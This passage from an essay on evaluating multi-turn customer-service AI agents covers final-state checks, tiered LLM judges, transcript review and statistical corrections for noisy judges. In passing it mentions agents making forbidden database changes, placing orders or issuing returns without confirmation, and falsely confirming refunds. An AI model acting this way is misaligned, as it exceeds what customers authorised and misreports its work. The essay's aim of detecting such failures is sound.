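reward = (1 if the database matches the goal, otherwise 0) × (1 if the replies contain the required facts, otherwise 0)

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent succeeds only if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database, and includes "54.04" and "41.64" somewhere in its replies, in any wording.

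This works only if each task has a single right outcome. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' instructions until they found no ambiguity, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to look for tasks that almost never succeeded.

The kettle conversation would score 0 on such a test because the database would show no refund. So would a conversation in which the coffee assistant never placed a confirmed order. Yao and colleagues did not measure how many more failures their check finds than an LLM judge does. The closest evidence is Im's experiment, in which a judge passed at least 10 of 11 conversations where the agent had made a forbidden change. A comparison with the correct final database should have failed all 11.

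An agent can behave badly and still leave a database that matches the expected one. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm it. The coffee assistant that placed unconfirmed orders would also pass whenever the customer turned out to want the order.

A score of 0 also doesn't show where the conversation went wrong. The researchers had to read the conversations to find out why GPT-4o failed 40 shop tasks. Four failures came from faulty customer instructions. Of the other 36, about 55% involved wrong details in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer, 25% a decision that broke policy, and 19% a request that the agent only partly completed. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that checking the final state overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction, but still uses this method, partly because other researchers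 report their results that way.

Checking intermediate steps can help narrow down the fault. According to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the ToolSandbox benchmark tests for intermediate milestones and forbidden events as well as the final result. For the coffee assistant, placing an order before confirmation would be a forbidden event. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes business tasks that each list the expected database changes, the forbidden side effects and what the agent must tell the user. However, someone has to write these checks for every task, and an agent that solves a problem in an unexpected but legitimate way may miss a milestone.

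τ-bench also measures consistency, with a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. GPT-4o solved about 61% of shop tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, only 2% would have survived eight attempts, so the model must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a team can run the same calculation on any assistant.

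Real customers' goals aren't annotated, so the method is mostly limited to tests before release. Those tests use simulated customers, which *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues are unreliable stand-ins for people. A shop can still apply part of the idea to live traffic by checking that every message announcing a refund has a matching entry in the payment system. That would catch the false confirmation but not the kettle case, in which the assistant never claimed to have paid.

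### Critical misses before brand voice

An eBay team kept the LLM judge but changed the order in which it considers things. eBay had been scoring its shopping assistant from 1 to 5 on "Resolution", or how well a response satisfied the user's request. Long or polished answers sometimes scored higher than accurate ones, and a friendly reply to "hey there!" lost points for not completing a task.

Singh, Bhadouria and colleagues (2026), in *Structured & Tiered Agentic Response Evaluation (STARe)*, replaced it with three stages:

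1. Yes/no checks look for critical misses, such as forgetting earlier context, misunderstanding the user, inventing facts or breaking policy. Any one of these makes the response Bad.
2. A judge sorts the request into one of about 20 types and grades the response as Bad, Acceptable or Excellent against expectations for that type.
3. Only Excellent responses reach the checks on eBay's tone of voice, structure and next steps. A fault there lowers the grade to Acceptable.

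Good style therefore can't make up for forgetting an order number, whereas in the weighted rubric for sales chats, high marks elsewhere could outweigh a memory failure. The assistant's second request for the kettle buyer's order number should fail at the first stage, which covers memory loss and repetition.

The team tested agreement on 500 examples, with extra examples of rare errors. It reports Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, first for four human experts and then with the LLM judge included. The second figure flatters the judge if it pools all five raters, as it appears to. Five raters make ten pairs, six of which contain only humans, so the humans' agreement with each other dominates the result. The last column gives a rough estimate of agreement between the judge and the humans alone:

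implied agreement = (10 × pooled kappa − 6 × human kappa) ÷ 4

| Category | Stage | Humans | Humans and judge | Implied human–judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context understanding | Critical miss | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Policy and safety | Critical miss | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Content substance | Quality | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Tone and voice | Penalty | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Structure and clarity | Penalty | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

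The judge still does well on context, which is encouraging for a team worried about forgotten allergies. The 0.93 listed for the judge in the paper's text is actually the humans' figure for that category. Agreement is weaker on content substance, the category closest to whether the shopper got what they needed, but the human experts also found it hard to agree on that category.

Singh and colleagues report that agreement between raters was more than 30% higher than with the old judge on "similar instances", but they don't say whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. They also found that model-detected errors appeared 1.63 times as often in conversations that users rated negatively as in those rated positively. This is a useful outside check, but it comes from a small subset of users who left feedback, and they advise caution.

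STARe grades one response at a time, in the context of the conversation before it, so a team also needs a rule for grading whole conversations, such as failing any conversation that contains a Bad response. That rule might still miss a refund that the assistant never issued.

### Ada's verdicts on whole transcripts

Ada, a company that sells customer-service agents, gives its judge the whole transcript of a conversation. For each metric, such as policy adherence or appropriate escalation to a human, the judge returns success, fail or not applicable, with reasons. *Custom metrics for conversation analysis* (Melidis, 2026) describes how Ada developed the system. Melidis works at Ada, and no outsider has published a check of his account.

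Ada first called the judge separately for every metric. One test covered about 1,800 conversations and eight metrics, for a total of about 14,400 verdicts. That was too expensive for production, so Ada switched to a single call that returns every verdict and kept the separate calls for experiments.

The single call introduced a problem that was harder to notice. If the judge formatted one verdict wrongly, the software dropped it, and a conversation with eight metrics appeared to have seven. Ada fixed this by requiring a strict output format. It also had the judge write its reasoning before the verdict and give a confidence score, so reviewers can focus on borderline cases.

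Rewriting the metric definitions raised one metric for detecting risk by about 11 percentage points and another for predicting customer sentiment by about six. Melidis doesn't say what those points measure. The natural reading is accuracy against human labels, but they could also be changes in the share of conversations flagged, which would be a very different result.

Ada found the remaining errors when it compared the judge's predictions with customer surveys. One metric predicts a customer's Net Promoter Score, which is based on how likely the customer is to recommend the company. The predicted scores were distributed differently from the real ones. Melidis concludes that the judge lacked context about what each business means by a good conversation.

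To address this, Ada puts examples labeled by the client's own staff into the judge's prompt. Ada plans to use the most recent examples, because a client's idea of "good" changes over time. The first version uses one fixed, hand-picked example per metric, and Ada was still building the system to update them. Melidis reports no measured gain from this recalibration.

When Ada measures how accurately a judge predicts customer satisfaction, comparing the overall distributions won't be enough. A judge could correctly predict that 20% of customers are unhappy but pick the wrong customers. Ada has surveys from the same conversations, so it can check each prediction against that customer's response.

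A single call that covers all the metrics may also lead the judge to confuse them, as judges did in the research on style scores. Ada could test this by running both designs on the same conversations. Neither design would detect a false refund confirmation.

### Can a judge find one bad reply?

Giving a judge the whole transcript helps only if the judge can use it. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of conversations about the same document, such as a biomedical abstract or a company's annual report. One conversation in each pair has a flaw in exactly one turn. The judge has to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and gets credit only if all three are right.

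The seven types of flaw include contradicting an earlier answer, forgetting an instruction and inventing an answer. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations. Of 1,200 pairs, 652 passed the checks and later filtering.

Tang and colleagues rated 21 judges on the Elo scale, which chess players use, and rated each pair's difficulty on the same scale. The chance that a judge gets a pair right is then:

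chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((pair's rating − judge's rating) ÷ 400))

The table applies this to pairs of median difficulty for two kinds of flaw. The assistant either answers an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant (rating 1525) or invents an answer that the document doesn't contain (rating 849).

| Judge | Rating | Failed to ask | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
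| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1342 | 26% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 867 | 2% | 53% |

The ratings leave out pairs on which all the judges did equally well or badly, so they don't measure success rates in ordinary conversations, but they do show how much the choice of judge matters. GPT-OSS-120B came second to last, although it had agreed closely with the panel of frontier models in the rubric-training experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. Checking a single answer against a list is evidently much easier than finding a flaw somewhere in a conversation.

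Weak judges also tended to give the same diagnosis whatever the flaw, overusing the label "evasion" by up to 41.6 percentage points. The best judge stayed within two points of the true share on every type. The coffee assistant's judge may have overused brand voice because its form offered no better option, but the judges in RankJudge had seven clearly defined categories and some still gave mostly one diagnosis. Adding categories to a rubric may therefore do little for a team with a weak judge.

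Tang and colleagues tried four new prompts for Claude Opus 4.7, with hints about the categories, decision rules and more reasoning. None made it as accurate as the older Opus 4.6. They conclude that switching judges works better than tuning prompts. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one model, and Ada's experience seems to contradict it. Both results can be right if Ada's original definitions were unclear, because a better definition can correct what a judge looks for without improving its ability to find it.

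RankJudge also gives a reason not to use the same model to write the conversations and judge them. When Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh as a judge and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed.

Judging is harder in production in one respect, because the judge has only one conversation and no better version to compare it with. The RankJudge conversations also involve no carts or refunds. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (Negi, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) tests a prototype assistant for drivers, which is closer to a working product. In the paper's example, a driver asks for a route to Marienplatz in Munich without tolls and then asks to avoid highways too, but the assistant keeps suggesting the A9 highway. After eight turns, it has completed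 one of the driver's nine goals.

Twelve people and six LLM judges scored 37 conversations from 0 to 2 on following instructions, handling context, planning and safety. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini each had an average agreement (kappa) of 0.68 with the humans, slightly above the 0.65 among the humans themselves. The other four LLM judges had averages between 0.57 and 0.60.

For pass/fail verdicts, the study reports an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall. GPT-5 scored 0.97 and GPT-5-mini 0.94 against the human majority. In the main experiment, 82.7% of conversations failed when simulated drivers deliberately provoked errors. If the 37 conversations had a similar failure rate and F1 was calculated on failures, the models' scores may be less impressive than they look, because a judge that failed every conversation would score about 0.91.

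The scoring rule can also hide a safety failure. It averages the four quality scores and the share of goals completed, and passes a conversation if the result is at least 0.75. A conversation with the lowest mark for safety and full marks for everything else would score 0.80 and pass, however accurate the judge is. STARe's first stage avoids this problem.

Negi and colleagues also had their judge label the type of failure in each turn, but they did not compare those labels with human ones. Their study therefore supports using a good judge for an overall verdict on a conversation, but offers less support for trusting the judge's account of what went wrong and when.

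### Narrow criteria from failed transcripts

STARe's human experts agreed much more about memory errors than about overall substance. That fits the case for narrow metrics that each cover one observable behavior. "Did the assistant ask for information that the customer had already given?" is easier to judge than "Was this a good conversation?" An engineer can also use the answer to decide what to fix, whereas a drop in a general quality score could have many causes.

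No one should expect one narrow metric to cover everything. Brand voice is a narrow criterion too, and scoring it hid the missing refund. Coverage has to come from the whole set of metrics, so how a team chooses that set is important. A list written in a meeting will contain the failures people can already imagine. At Lumivate, half of the fault patterns that reviewers found by reading transcripts had no category in the rubric.

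hamel.dev's *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* (2025), part of an FAQ by the evaluation specialists Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, describes how to read transcripts for this purpose. The reader first decides whether the whole conversation met the user's goal, pass or fail. For a failure, they read the messages before the tool calls and note only the first thing that went wrong, since later errors often follow from it.

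In the kettle conversation, the first failure is that the assistant asks for the order number again. The FAQ recommends reproducing a failure as simply as possible, so the team could put the order number and the refund request into one message. If the assistant still doesn't issue the refund, the problem isn't memory. If it does, the team can replay the real conversation up to the customer's choice of card and test what the assistant says next. The FAQ calls this N-1 testing and says it often works better than fully simulated conversations because the earlier turns are real.

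Langfuse's 2025 guide *Evaluating Multi-Turn Conversations* shows how to turn such a failure into a metric. In its example, a user mentions high blood pressure and a doctor's advice to cut back on processed food, then asks for a loaded nachos recipe, which the bot provides. The team collects similar conversations, removes the last reply from each, and scores new replies on whether they acknowledge the user's dietary restriction. The team then uses the collection as a regression test for later versions.

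Both pages give practical advice but no measurements. Neither compares teams that read transcripts with teams that don't, or reports how many failures the method finds. The best support for reading transcripts is indirect and comes from studies like the one at Lumivate.

A larger set of metrics also produces more false alarms. If 10 checks each wrongly flag 1% of good conversations, independently of one another, about 10% of good conversations will get at least one flag. With 20 checks, about 18% will. A team may therefore want only the most serious and reliable checks to block a release.

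The choice of transcripts matters even more. If reviewers read only the conversations the judge flags, they will never find the kind of failure it misses, so some of the transcripts they read have to come from a random sample.

### From flags to a failure rate

A random sample with human labels also lets a team work out what the judge's flags mean. The share of conversations that a judge flags, *p*, mixes real failures with false alarms. If π is the true failure rate:

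*p* = recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (*p* + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 10% of conversations, catches only a fifth of the real failures, and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations (a specificity of 0.99). Then the true failure rate is π = 0.09 ÷ 0.19, or about 47%. Out of 1,000 conversations, around 474 failed, and the judge flagged about 95 of those and about five good ones. A dashboard that reported a 10% failure rate would understate the true rate by a factor of nearly five.

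The answer depends heavily on error rates that the team can only estimate:

| Recall | Specificity | Estimated failure rate if the judge flags 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.99 | 47% |
| 0.15 | 0.99 | 64% |
| 0.30 | 0.99 | 31% |
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 33% |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 0.87 | 0.97 | 8% |

The last row roughly matches the judge in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to correct a count of similar pairs in peer reviews. The correction is small with a judge that good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is with a recall of 0.20. The formula also needs a judge that flags bad conversations more often than good ones, a condition stated in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

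Recall and specificity may also change with each new version of the assistant. If most of the old version's failures were lost carts and most of the new one's are forgotten allergies, the old recall figure could be badly wrong for the new version. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* also assumes that error rates carry over from one setting to another. It applies rates measured partly on AI reviews to pairs of human reviews, and calls this assumption plausible but untested.

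### Zero flags and human-read samples

Zero flags are the hardest result to interpret. If a check with a recall of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.99 flags nothing, the formula gives an impossible failure rate of about −5%. Lumivate's gate caught none of the known defects in its second batch and raised no false alarms, so its estimated recall is 0 and the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. Such a check would flag nothing at any failure rate from 0% to 100%.

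If the team knew that recall was 0.20, zero flags in 100 conversations would mean a failure rate of at most about 15%. With a recall of 0.06, the upper limit would be 50%. But a team that has seen its judge catch almost nothing can't rule out a recall close to zero, so it has no useful upper limit on the failure rate.

A person can estimate the failure rate by reading 100 randomly chosen conversations. If the true rate is π, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − π)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when π is about 3%. A reader who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3%. For *n* conversations with no failures, this upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, so lowering it to 1% takes 300 conversations. If the reader finds five failures in 100, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%.

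This assumes that the reader notices every failure. If they notice half, the limit doubles to 6%. Random samples also tend to miss rare but dangerous cases. If one customer in 100 mentions an allergy, a sample of 100 will contain about one such conversation, so the team should draw a separate sample of allergy conversations.

### Combining people with a noisy judge

Human reading is slow and judges are cheap, so statisticians have looked for ways to use both. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the Rogan–Gladen formula with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. In a version called PPI++:

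estimated failure rate = failure rate in the human sample + λ × (judge's flag rate elsewhere − judge's flag rate in the human sample)

Suppose people read 200 random conversations and find that 15% failed. The judge flags 3% of those 200 and 5% of the 10,000 conversations nobody read. The higher flag rate suggests that the sample had slightly fewer failures than average. With λ = 1, the estimate rises by the full 2-point difference to 17%. With λ = 0, it stays at 15%. The value of λ depends on how well the judge's flags track the human labels. If the judge never flags anything, the estimate is the same as the human one.

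Chen and colleagues tried both methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. They used 10% of the human votes and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The Rogan–Gladen intervals for a model's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes them almost useless. The intervals from PPI++ and two similar methods were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should.

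Even so, the judges contributed very little. The 10% samples contained only 41 to 49 human votes, and by the standard formula those votes alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The better method limited the damage from weak judges but couldn't make them informative. Rogan–Gladen still has one practical advantage. If the judge's error rates stay the same, a team can in principle reuse them on a new version without labeling new conversations.

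For a release gate, a team needs a decision more than an estimate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a test of whether the failure rate is below a chosen limit. They first convert the limit into a flag rate:

flag limit = false-alarm rate + (recall − false-alarm rate) × tolerated failure rate

They then subtract a margin from the flag limit to allow for uncertainty, including uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the team tolerates 5% failures, and its judge has a recall of 0.20 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, measured on 20 failed and 200 good conversations. At a 5% failure rate, this judge would flag 1.95% of conversations, so that is the limit before the margin. With 10,000 judged conversations and a 5% risk of passing a bad version, the margin lowers the limit to about 0.6%. Even a flawless assistant would normally fail this test, because the judge flags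 1% of good conversations.

If recall is 0.90 and the other figures stay the same, the final limit is about 4.2%, and a version with a true failure rate below roughly 3.5% would usually pass. Feng and colleagues prove that their test has more power than human labels alone only when the judge is good enough. They also found a large gap in the test's performance between estimating the judge's error rates and knowing them exactly. Labeling more conversations, especially failed ones, is the direct way to narrow that gap.
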